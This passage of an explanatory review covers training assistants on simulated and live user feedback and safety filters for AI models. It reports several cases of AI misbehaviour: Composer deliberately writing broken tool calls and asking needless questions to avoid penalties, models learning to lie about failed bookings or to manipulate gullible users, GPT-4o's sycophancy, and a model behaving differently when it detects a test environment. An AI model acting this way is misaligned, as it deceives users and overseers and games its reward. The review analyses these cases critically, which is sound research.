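
sigmoid(β × [ln(probability with the note) − ln(probability without it)])

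With β = 1, a token that becomes twice as likely gets a weight of 2/3, and one that becomes half as likely gets 1/3. So the agent learns more from the parts of its reply that still look good in hindsight. This raised the average score to 31.09. The finished agent works without any notes or private thoughts.

All nine test users were simulators, among them GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and several models built to imitate people. The agents improved with all nine, so they had probably not just learned the quirks of MIMESIS. This is weaker evidence that they would improve with people, because an assistant in Suh and colleagues' study gained 12 points with two unfamiliar simulators but showed no measurable gain with human users.

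### When part of the message is missing

In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only how much of a simulated user's message reached the agent, rather than imitating difficult people as a whole. They split each of the user's replies into sentences and replaced some at random with the word "inaudible". The simulator still had its full messages, so it resembled a customer who believes they have explained everything. The goals, rewards and training method stayed the same.

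They trained small Qwen models on shopping tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and on booking tasks from a test called ToolWOZ. These are the success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Replies in training | Shopping, full replies | Shopping, 40% masked | Booking, full replies | Booking, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Full | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
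| 20% masked | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Every agent did worse when sentences were missing from replies, and practising with such replies didn't solve the problem. The largest apparent gain in the table was for bookings, from 74.6% to 77.1%, but three runs of the same set-up differed by as much as 6.1 points. Mixing full and masked replies, or increasing the masking gradually, didn't produce gains larger than this variation either.

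When Bao and colleagues warned the agent that replies might be incomplete, it asked questions about five times as often after a masked message in the booking tasks. This made little difference to success with 40% masking, which rose by 1.9 points for the original model and fell by 1.2 points for the one trained on full replies.

To find out why, the researchers returned to 150 moments in booking conversations where masking seemed to have removed a detail the task needed, and tried different continuations. Restoring the full reply raised success by 11 points. Asking the customer once, at that moment, to repeat the message recovered 41% of this gain, or 25% in the 105 cases the researchers confirmed on checking. Asking every time something was masked recovered only 12%. Most missing sentences didn't matter to the task, and the agent was poor at telling which ones did.

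### Giving credit to the right turn

How GRPO assigns credit may be part of the difficulty. If an agent asks for the missing departure time and then books the wrong airport, its good question gets the same negative credit as the bad booking. Masking replies makes it even harder to learn from the result of a whole conversation, because success then depends partly on which sentences happened to be masked.

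Bao and colleagues therefore had the agent write a note before each action, hidden from the user, recording what the task needs, what is missing and how its latest attempts to fill the gap went. Their method, state-grouped policy optimization (STAGPO), looks for turns in different conversations about the same task where the notes describe the same situation. It needs matching turns from at least three conversations, and then compares what happened after each:

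step credit = (R − average R of the matching turns) / (standard deviation of final rewards for the task)

R is the final reward multiplied by 0.95 once for each remaining turn, so a quicker success gives a higher R. The method limits the step credit to between −3 and +3 and adds it to the ordinary GRPO credit.

Suppose three conversations reach a point where the agent knows the customer wants to fly on Friday but not at what time. In one, the agent asks and completes the booking two turns later, so R is 0.95², or about 0.90. In the other two it guesses and fails, so R is 0. The average is 0.30. If the standard deviation for the task is 0.5, asking gets a step credit of about +1.2 and each guess gets −0.6. Since the agent had the same information in all three conversations, the difference in credit reflects its decision more than the luck that came before it.

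With masked replies in both training and testing, the 4-billion-parameter agent completed 81.5% of bookings with STAGPO and 74.8% with ordinary GRPO. For the 2-billion-parameter agent, the figures were 76.8% and 72.0%. When the smaller agent wrote the same notes but learned with ordinary GRPO, it completed only 60.1%, so the notes alone don't explain the improvement. Results for shopping were less convincing, with the larger agent just one point ahead of the best alternative on a test of 24 tasks.

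Most of STAGPO's benefit seems to come from better credit assignment in general, although Bao and colleagues say that it makes training with masked replies useful. A 4-billion-parameter agent trained with STAGPO on full replies completed 80.8% of bookings when replies were masked, almost the same as the 81.5% for one trained with masking. For the smaller agent, training with masking raised the rate from 72.9% to 76.8%, a more promising gain but still smaller than the largest difference between identical runs.

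These results are compatible with the advantage Suh and colleagues found for a more realistic simulator. Masking removes information at random but leaves a visible sign that something is missing, and the customer is still as willing to answer any sensible question. A customer who forgets to mention a noon appointment gives no such sign and might leave before being asked.

### Leaving the recorded path

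Recordings make simulators more realistic, but they only show how people reacted to what an assistant actually did. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) studied this limitation using recordings of software developers working with coding agents. For example, a developer may have complained that an agent saved a change to the project too early. If a new agent waits, sending it the same complaint makes no sense.

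An existing simulator, SWE-Together, is meant to avoid this by following a script that lists the developer's later messages and when to send each one. But the script has no suitable message when the new agent does something different. In 96.1% of 178 replayed sessions, this simulator gave at least one passive reply, such as accepting the work or telling the agent to carry on. An agent trained with such a user would get little correction when it tried something new.

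Kim and colleagues replaced the script with a model of what the developer wanted. This model lists each goal, the criteria for meeting it, and the conditions that would lead the developer to raise or drop it. After every turn, a language model checks the agent's work against the list, updates the state of each goal and writes a reply in the developer's style, so it would object to an early save only if one had occurred. Passive replies appeared in 5.6% of replays.

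To test whether SWE-WhatIf adapted sensibly, Kim and colleagues replayed 89 sessions with two agents. They told one to repeat the actions that had annoyed the real developer and the other to avoid them. The second should complete more of the work and need fewer messages from the user. With the scripted simulator, it won 55.6% of comparisons, which could be chance. With SWE-WhatIf, it won 66.3%, a significant difference. However, in 52.2% of replays, SWE-WhatIf asked for work that the real developer never requested. Kim and colleagues used it to evaluate agents, so its value for training is untested.

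A fine-tuned simulator can write something new, but like a reward model, it can go out of date as training changes the assistant. The simulator in Suh and colleagues' study learned only from people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and continuing for only a few turns, before the simulator's errors build up. But an assistant trained only one or two turns ahead may not learn to ask questions that only help later in the conversation. They also suggest releasing the improved assistant from time to time, recording how people respond to it and retraining the simulator on those conversations. This would keep the simulator up to date but bring back some of the expense of human data that simulation was meant to avoid.

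## Does training on live users close the gap?

A developer can release the model, record how customers react and train on that, instead of building a better imitation of the user. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, does this with its own model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that it is much easier to simulate the computer that runs an agent's commands than the person who directs the agent. Training on real users avoids the errors that a simulated user would add.

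Live training supplements simulated practice. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks, in environments that copy real sessions as closely as possible. Even the computer is hard to copy perfectly. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes detect a fake environment and then behaves differently than it does with customers. Test prompts also tend to include more detail than people's real requests. In Cursor's own benchmark, built from its engineers' real sessions, the median task description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks.

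### A new version every five hours

The live cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor releases a version of Composer and collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with it.
2. Software turns what users did, such as keeping an edit or complaining about it, into rewards.
3. The developers update the model's parameters using these rewards.
4. They run the new version through a set of tests, and release it if nothing has become significantly worse.

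The whole cycle takes about five hours, which is fast enough to keep the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues add that the rewards are still noisy and that they need very large batches to make progress.

They ran an A/B test, giving different versions of the product to different users at the same time. With live training, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The account omits sample sizes and margins of error, and it is unclear whether the percentages are relative. If they are, the gains are small. For comparison, users of a different coding agent in the *SWE-chat* recordings pushed back after about 46% of prompts, and a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to about 44.6%. But a company that releases several versions a day can accumulate many small gains, and these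 gains come from people doing their own work.

### Two ways to avoid a bad mark

Composer also found ways to score well without helping, and Jackson and colleagues describe two of them.

To read a file or run a program, the model has to write a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to write a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure then never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

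The other case involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if not, and a question earns 0. An edit with a 30% chance of success earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so asking scores better even when the request is clear. In this example, editing scores better once the chance of success is above 50%. In Cursor's actual reward, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, and without a correction the model would have edited less and less. The developers noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward to stabilize it, though they don't describe the new formula.

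Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make such tricks harder to get away with, because people trying to get something done will object. This works only when their objections affect the reward. Someone whose task ended in a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had thrown that example out. The developers discovered the needless questions through their own monitoring. Coding agents in general seem to ask too few questions, as the *SWE-chat* sessions suggested, so a developer can't fix the needless ones by discouraging all questions.

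### Hearts and goodbyes

Cursor can check whether an edit is still in the code. Most conversations leave nothing comparable to check, so developers of chat assistants rely on signs of approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its assistant on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later.

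Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Across ten versions of the assistant that hadn't been trained on hearts, the model's average score was closely correlated (0.95) with the change in hearts from real users. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight predicted hearts had relative to rewards for helpfulness and safety. Users sent each version at least a million prompts.

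| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The paper's introduction says the 28% increase came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with the last row. Safety scores also fell, partly because people seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right.

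The goodbyes arose because people often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to have one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the original. Meta's assistant asked too few questions because closing remarks got hearts, whereas Composer asked too many because questions were safe, and neither reward depended on whether the user needed to be asked.

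The 28% increase is also small in absolute terms. Only about 0.1% of replies got a heart to begin with, so the gain amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The increase was statistically very clear, but 99,872 of every 100,000 replies still got no heart, and the reward model had to treat a satisfied user who didn't leave one the same way as an unhappy user.

Meta has used live traffic on a larger scale for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of models that the company refined with data from internal and outside users. In week-long A/B tests, seven of eight new models increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of its depth. These results show that training on live data can raise a metric that a company chooses, but engagement doesn't measure whether people were better off for chatting more.

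### Learning whom to please

Averages can also hide what happens to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models played the users who gave the ratings, in four settings where the researchers expected problems.

| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
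|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A user who made the harmful choice and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

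The model had been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, but within a few rounds of further training it no longer did.

Not every real user would reward harmful advice, so Williams and colleagues made most users in the therapy setting sensible. The rest had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else proper advice. The results held when the descriptions did not say these users were gullible.

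A simple example shows why this happens and why it is hard to notice. Suppose the 98% approve only of good advice and the 2% approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone good advice gets 98% approval, and one that gives everyone encouragement gets 2%. A model that can tell the groups apart and give each what it approves of gets 100%, so training will favour it. A company watching the overall approval rate would see it rise by just two points and would probably be pleased.

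The researchers tried two kinds of safeguard. They mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. None of the four versions of the veto they tried was consistently the best. In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to spot.

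Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did little to reveal the problem. Models trained with only 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model. Adding safety data improved some scores without making the model safer for the users the model targeted. These tests use general questions, and the bad behaviour appeared only with a certain kind of user.

How far this applies to real products depends on whether such users exist and rate responses this way. Williams and colleagues wrote the rule that susceptible users approve of harmful support, so their experiment isn't evidence that real users do. They argue that a small minority of such users is enough, and that testing this by deploying the models to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. The models are also old and small by current standards, and conversations lasted only one or two turns. Within a year, though,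 one company had trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from an enormous number of real users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

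OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the failure on focusing too much on short-term feedback, without fully accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Later that week, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to how fresh the model's data was. Each change had looked good on its own. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. That was an early assessment, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the effect came from the ratings alone.

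Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each candidate, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were thinking more of its tone and style than of sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because it gave more weight to the offline and A/B results than to the testers' impressions.

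An A/B test couldn't have settled whether the model had improved, because it measured the same thing as the new reward. If a model learns to get thumbs-up by agreeing with people, a test that counts thumbs-up will show an improvement. The testers had an advantage because they judged the model by something other than whether they had enjoyed the conversation.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some models first to volunteers, and revise its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. OpenAI made these commitments in the week of the failure, so they don't show whether the changes worked. The company also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had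 a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a primary focus of its safety work.

### How users rate advice that may harm them

Anthropic has since published figures on how people rate such advice. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations discussed earlier, *Who's in Charge?*, also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumb up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. An AI classifier looked for three kinds of risk:

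- the user could come away with false beliefs, for instance because Claude confirmed a theory about being followed;
- the user handed a moral judgement to Claude, such as whether a partner was "toxic";
- the user handed over a personal decision or action, such as what to write to an ex-partner.

For all three kinds of risk, users gave a thumbs-up more often when the risk was moderate or severe than they did on average across all rated interactions. Severe cases are rare. Anthropic estimates that the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurs in about one conversation in 1,300. But severe cases are concentrated in conversations about relationships, health and similar subjects, where people care most about the answer.

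Users approved less often than average when the conversation contained signs that they had sent a message Claude wrote, or otherwise acted against their own values. This is partly due to the method, because one of the signs was an expression of regret, and people who regret following advice seldom give it a thumbs-up. Users who had adopted false beliefs still approved more often than average.

The data can't show that users liked the conversations because of the risk. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who come for support may also give a thumbs-up more readily, although the same pattern appeared within every subject area.

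They also tested a preference model, Anthropic's name for a reward model, that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 prompts written to invite risky answers, they used it to select the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Selecting from more replies made the chosen answers neither much riskier nor much safer. A reward with broader aims therefore seems neither to favour risky answers, as users do, nor to penalise them. Adding live users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to such a reward could make it favour them.

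### Who reacts at all

Few of a model's many live users say what they think of its answers. *WildFeedback* (2024) is a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT in which users commented on the answers. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 38,992 of the 1.02 million conversations behind it, a little under 4%, contained any feedback. Much of that feedback was vague, such as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural".

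The count depends heavily on what qualifies as feedback. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort users' messages in WildChat.

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Opening request | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with a correction or more detail | 26.5% |
| The same request again, with nothing added | 4.8% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.3% |

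More than a quarter of messages therefore contain some information about what the model should have done, though many only add a detail without judging the answer. After the fifth turn, the share is 83%. Most people still writing by then are trying to get an answer fixed, because those who were content with the first answer or gave up on it have left.

This makes ratings a skewed sample as well as a small one. For example, the 7 a.m. flight might suit 600 of the 1,000 customers who are offered it. If 1% of the satisfied customers press thumbs-up and 0.5% of the others press thumbs-down before leaving, the airline receives six good ratings and two bad ones. It sees 75% approval for an offer that suited 60% of customers. Having more customers would reduce the random error in this figure but would not bring it closer to 60%.

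The sample can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* found that risky conversations became more common among rated ones during 2025. The researchers couldn't establish why, but one explanation they suggest is that better models make fewer simple mistakes, so people send fewer ratings about those, and emotional conversations make up a larger share of the remaining ratings. A developer who trains on the ratings would then give those conversations more and more influence without deciding to.

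Better interface design can improve the feedback people give. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users and identified four barriers to good feedback, including a lack of common ground with the system and difficulty verifying its answers. They then built a chat interface with aids aimed at each barrier. Twenty people used both this interface and ordinary ChatGPT, and they gave better and more frequent feedback with the aids. The study was small and its participants knew that someone was interested in their opinion, so the effect on busy customers could be weaker.

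### Learning from the next message

If people rarely press rating buttons but often write back, their replies may be a better source of feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a way to turn those replies into a training signal without ratings or a reward model. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only."

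The method resembles the coaching notes that Phan and colleagues used with their simulator, except that the hint comes from a real person. The model rates each token of its first answer again with the complaint in view, and the credit for a token is

ln(probability with the user's next message in view / probability without it)

Suppose the comma after "YES" has a probability of 0.5 without the complaint in view and 0.05 with it. Its credit is ln(0.1), or about −2.3, so training makes the comma less likely. If the probability of "YES" itself rises from 0.6 to 0.9, its credit is about +0.4. When the next message is unrelated to the answer, such as a request to multiply 27 by 4 after an email draft, the probabilities barely change, so the model learns almost nothing from that message.

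Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on about 14,000 conversations, either from *WildFeedback* or picked at random from WildChat. Scores are percentages on standard tests:

| Model and training data | AlpacaEval | Following exact instructions | Hard mathematics and coding prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, *WildFeedback* | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 |
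| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, *WildFeedback* | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 |

In AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares the model's answers with another model's. Most of the changes are improvements, and most are small. Still, ordinary complaints and corrections helped even though nobody had labelled them. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in these conversations instead cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the benefit came from what the users wrote back.

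Jin and colleagues use a more familiar method. When a user asks for a correction, the model rewrites its answer, and DPO then trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. They also summarize each user's past conversations into a short profile, so that the model can learn that one person wants statistics and another wants brevity. Because the model shouldn't learn from every follow-up, a reward model discards any rewrite it scores below the original answer. The researchers found this kind of filtering essential, so the method still relies on a judge other than the user.

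Neither study, though, trained a model on real users' reactions to its own answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers in the recorded conversations, so Kleine Buening and colleagues' models learned from complaints about another model's mistakes. Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced the recorded answers with new ones from Llama, so a user may be objecting to something Llama never wrote. In another experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues did train models on fresh reactions, but from simulated users. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, one model suited that user well enough that a judge preferred it to the original more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

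Such quick learning carries a risk. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over time, because the method doesn't distinguish well-meant corrections from harmful ones. They also show that, under idealized assumptions, the method maximizes the hidden reward of whoever is talking to the model. If a model told someone that their neighbours were spying on them, and the person replied "you've opened my eyes", that reply would train the model to make the claim again.

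Developers can use some of the same methods without taking instructions from users. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the turn where the model had called a tool that didn't exist. It then trained the model towards what it would have done with the hint. One bad call among hundreds hardly affects the reward for a whole session, so the model learns more from a correction at that turn. Developers could use users' complaints to find such turns and still choose the corrections themselves.

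### When live reactions are a good guide

Live training has worked best where users can check the result before reacting to it. A programmer who keeps an edit has usually had some chance to run it. If the edit is bad, removing it also provides a training signal, and the damage can often be undone. Live training should also work well for many requests about format, length or tone, since users can judge whether they got what they wanted.

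Training on live users works badly when they rate an answer before they can tell whether it was useful or only pleasant. Someone who asks whether to confront a relative, for example, rates the answer before the confrontation. A company could wait for the outcome, but it would lose much of the advantage of live data. Cursor usually gets feedback from the user within an hour. If the real outcome took 30 days, a developer on a five-hour cycle could release 144 new versions in that time, and the feedback would be about a model that had already been replaced. Jackson and colleagues expect a milder form of this problem as coding agents work alone for hours, but they also expect clearer feedback, because users will be judging a finished piece of work.

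Companies do have one long-term measure, whether people come back, but Han and colleagues found this much harder to predict from individual replies than hearts were. Returning is also an ambiguous sign of satisfaction. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who consulted Claude compulsively, asking whether to shower or eat first, and who would rank among the most satisfied customers if judged by retention.

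Following people long enough to learn how things turned out also means keeping records of their lives. Anthropic stores ordinary Claude conversations only for a limited time, and privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations. Rating an answer on Claude shares the full conversation with the company, anonymously. That matters more when the question is about a marriage than when it is about a spreadsheet, so it may discourage feedback on personal conversations, where developers know least.

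Consent is harder to obtain from live users than from paid raters, who know that their judgements will train a model and don't rely on its answers. A person in distress who receives an experimental version does rely on its answers. OpenAI's plan to try some models on volunteers first would give people a choice, but the sample would be less typical. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and oversight in the use of data from live users, but don't propose a procedure.

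Even with willing users and honest ratings, training on live users reveals a harmful reaction only after somebody has had it. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 ends with a person acting dangerously on a misunderstanding, and one in 100 of those people reports it. The developer would receive one report per million conversations, after about 100 people had come to harm.

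## Can a model be made safe against reactions that nobody predicted?

Engineers who certify aircraft and cars have to identify dangerous reactions before they cause crashes. They list what other pilots or drivers might plausibly do, then look for a way of acting that stays safe in all of those cases.

Bajcsy and Fisac want AI models to do the same with their users. A model would have to withstand all the "allowed reactions", meaning every reaction that its developers consider possible, however unlikely.

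Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as always meeting a person's critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin. The model can then maximize helpfulness within those limits. An ordinary reward instead adds everything up, so a lot of helpfulness can outweigh a small chance of injury.

### Safe now and safe later

The proposal rests on four definitions:

- The failure set contains every situation in which, as far as the AI can tell, a critical need may have gone unmet.
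- The safety margin, written ℓ, measures how far a situation is from the failure set. It is negative inside the set.
- The allowed reactions are the things the person might do next, given what the AI knows so far.
- The safe set contains every situation from which the AI has some way of staying out of the failure set for good, whatever allowed reactions follow.

A situation can be outside the failure set and still not be safe. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow down by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 60 metres from a line of stationary traffic, it is in the safe set. If it is 35 metres away, it hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time.

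For a car, the failure set is fairly obvious. To define it for a chat assistant, Bajcsy and Fisac suggest drawing on general rules, common sense, what a person has told the assistant (about a severe allergy, for instance) and what it can infer from their behaviour. To see whether a language model has the necessary common sense, they showed GPT-4 a conversation in which an assistant helped a child make popcorn, and asked whether the child might have come to harm. GPT-4 replied that the bowl might not be microwave-safe, which Bajcsy and Fisac present as anecdotal evidence.

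### Playing against the worst reaction

To find the safe set, Bajcsy and Fisac treat the interaction as a game between the AI and an imagined person who is trying to cause a failure. The value of a situation z is

V(z) = max over AI policies [ min over allowed human behaviour ( min over time of ℓ ) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. It starts with the smallest safety margin during any one course of events. The imagined person then chooses the allowed reactions that make this margin as low as possible. V is that worst result under the AI policy that makes it highest. The situation is in the safe set if V is zero or more, but if V is negative, no policy can rule out a failure.

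Nobody could check every possible conversation, but the value can also be worked out one exchange at a time:

V(z) = max over AI outputs [ min over allowed reactions ( the smaller of ℓ(z) and V(next situation) ) ]

Developers could approximate the solution through self-play, training one network to keep the interaction safe and another to play a person trying to make it fail. The second network is meant to represent the worst case rather than a realistic user.

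The child with the metal bowl shows how this differs from going by the average. Bajcsy and Fisac give no numbers, so suppose that the bowl nearest to the child is glass 95% of the time and metal 5% of the time. If the assistant warns against metal, a child holding a metal bowl puts it back. The margins are invented too:

| Advice | Glass bowl (95%) | Metal bowl (5%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
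| "Use a bowl" | +2 | −1 | 1.85 | −1 |
| "Use a microwave-safe bowl, not metal" | +1.5 | +0.5 | 1.45 | +0.5 |

The shorter advice has a better average but a worse worst case. The longer advice would also have the better average if the accident with the metal bowl scored below −9 instead of −1. If only one child in a thousand had a metal bowl nearest, it would have to score below −499. Someone who goes by the average therefore needs good estimates of both how likely the accident is and how bad it is. The worst case is the same whether 5% or 0.1% of children have a metal bowl nearest.

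This also means that a reaction only a few users have gets as much weight as the most common one, as long as somebody has included it in the set.

### The safety filter

An assistant that always played this game would be very cautious and probably not much use. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore let an ordinary model do the talking and add a safety filter, a runtime mechanism with three parts:

- The fallback policy tries only to avoid failure and ignores the task.
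- The monitor checks each output the ordinary model proposes, and predicts whether the fallback could still keep things safe afterwards.
- The intervention rule lets the output through if it passes this check, and otherwise replaces it with one that does, such as the fallback's own output.

Suppose the ordinary model proposes "Take a bowl". The filter can let this through if the child always replies before using the microwave, because the assistant can still warn about metal in its next message. But if the child might go straight to the microwave, the warning has to come in this message, so the filter can't let the proposal through.

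Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem guarantees that if the monitor judges the starting situation safe under the fallback, the interaction never enters the failure set, whatever the ordinary model proposes and whichever allowed reactions occur. An output passes the check only if the fallback could still prevent failure afterwards. If the next proposal fails the check, the filter can therefore switch to the fallback, which the previous check found to work. The guarantee holds even with a poor fallback, but the filter then has to intervene more often.

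The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

1. The monitor is right about what the fallback can handle.
2. The person's reactions stay within the allowed set.
3. The AI's picture of the situation is accurate, including its picture of how the situation will change.

The third assumption is demanding for a chat assistant, because the theorem is about the AI's own estimate of whether something has gone wrong. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a chatbot that makes a racist remark and doesn't detect its effect on the user, so by its own estimate nothing has failed. Their published one-step formula also averages over what the AI will observe next, so it covers the worst case for the person's reaction but not for misleading observations.

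They acknowledge that a filter built from learned parts will probably offer only statistical assurance for the foreseeable future, and that very rare disasters could still get through.

### A guardrail that looks ahead

Bajcsy and Fisac have since helped build ReGuard, a filter for language models (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025, *From Refusal to Recovery*). ReGuard is a Llama model with 1 billion parameters that takes a text description of a situation and learns through reinforcement learning which actions lead to failure later. Most existing guardrails for language models block outputs that look harmful, but blocking an output doesn't help if, for example, a car is already heading for an obstacle.

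In the first of three simulated tasks, a language model steers a car between obstacles by answering multiple-choice questions. Here each guardrail drives the car by itself:

| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, with exact data from the simulator | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's verdict on each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
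| GPT-5 with minimal thinking, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Learning from outcomes in the simulator worked much better than learning from another model's judgments. But ReGuard's monitor flagged only 56% of the actions from which its fallback went on to fail. The theorem's guarantee assumes that the monitor identifies these actions correctly, so it doesn't apply to ReGuard.

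The researchers also used ReGuard to filter other models' driving, and compared it with a guardrail trained to recognize only actions that cause a crash at the next step. Adding a good recovery policy to that guardrail hardly helped, because it usually detected the danger too late to recover.

In the second task, a shopping agent could remove up to five items from a cart and had to get the total under $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and so did GPT-4o without special training. The original Llama model that ReGuard is based on succeeded with five.

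The third task is the closest to giving a person advice. A language model played a driver, and ReGuard could only talk to it. The driver reached the goal safely 44.9% of the time alone and 64.2% with ReGuard, which gave advice at 62% of steps. Another version of the driver listened only if the advice sounded urgent. ReGuard raised that driver's success rate from 26.4% to 41.6%, and learned to stress the danger and put the key instruction in capitals. In both cases Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so the task tested only whether it could get the driver to act on good advice.

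ReGuard leaves out the central part of the original proposal, the imagined person who chooses the worst reaction. Its formula selects the action with the best future margin. Nobody reacts in the first two tasks, and in the third the driver is one fixed model with two sets of instructions. The results are good evidence for looking several steps ahead, but they don't show that a filter can keep a model safe against a whole set of human reactions. Training also needs a simulator that reliably shows when something has gone wrong, and Pandya and colleagues say many of the tasks people give to AI agents still lack one.

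### People behind the wheel

In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) tested a safety filter on 83 people in a racing simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Participants drove on a model of the Silverstone circuit with one opponent. Each drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with one of two filters or no filter, then another five minutes without help. Everyone knew that they might get AI assistance in the middle session, but not what kind.

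Both filters used the same learned estimate of safety. The last-resort filter did nothing until the car was about to leave the safe set, then took over completely. The other, which the researchers call human-centred, looked for the action closest to the driver's own that satisfied

value after the action ≥ γ × value now

where γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9. If the value is 2, the driver can do anything that leaves it at 1.8 or above. If the value is 0.2, it can drop only to 0.18. The filter therefore limits how quickly the car can approach the edge, and small corrections come early.

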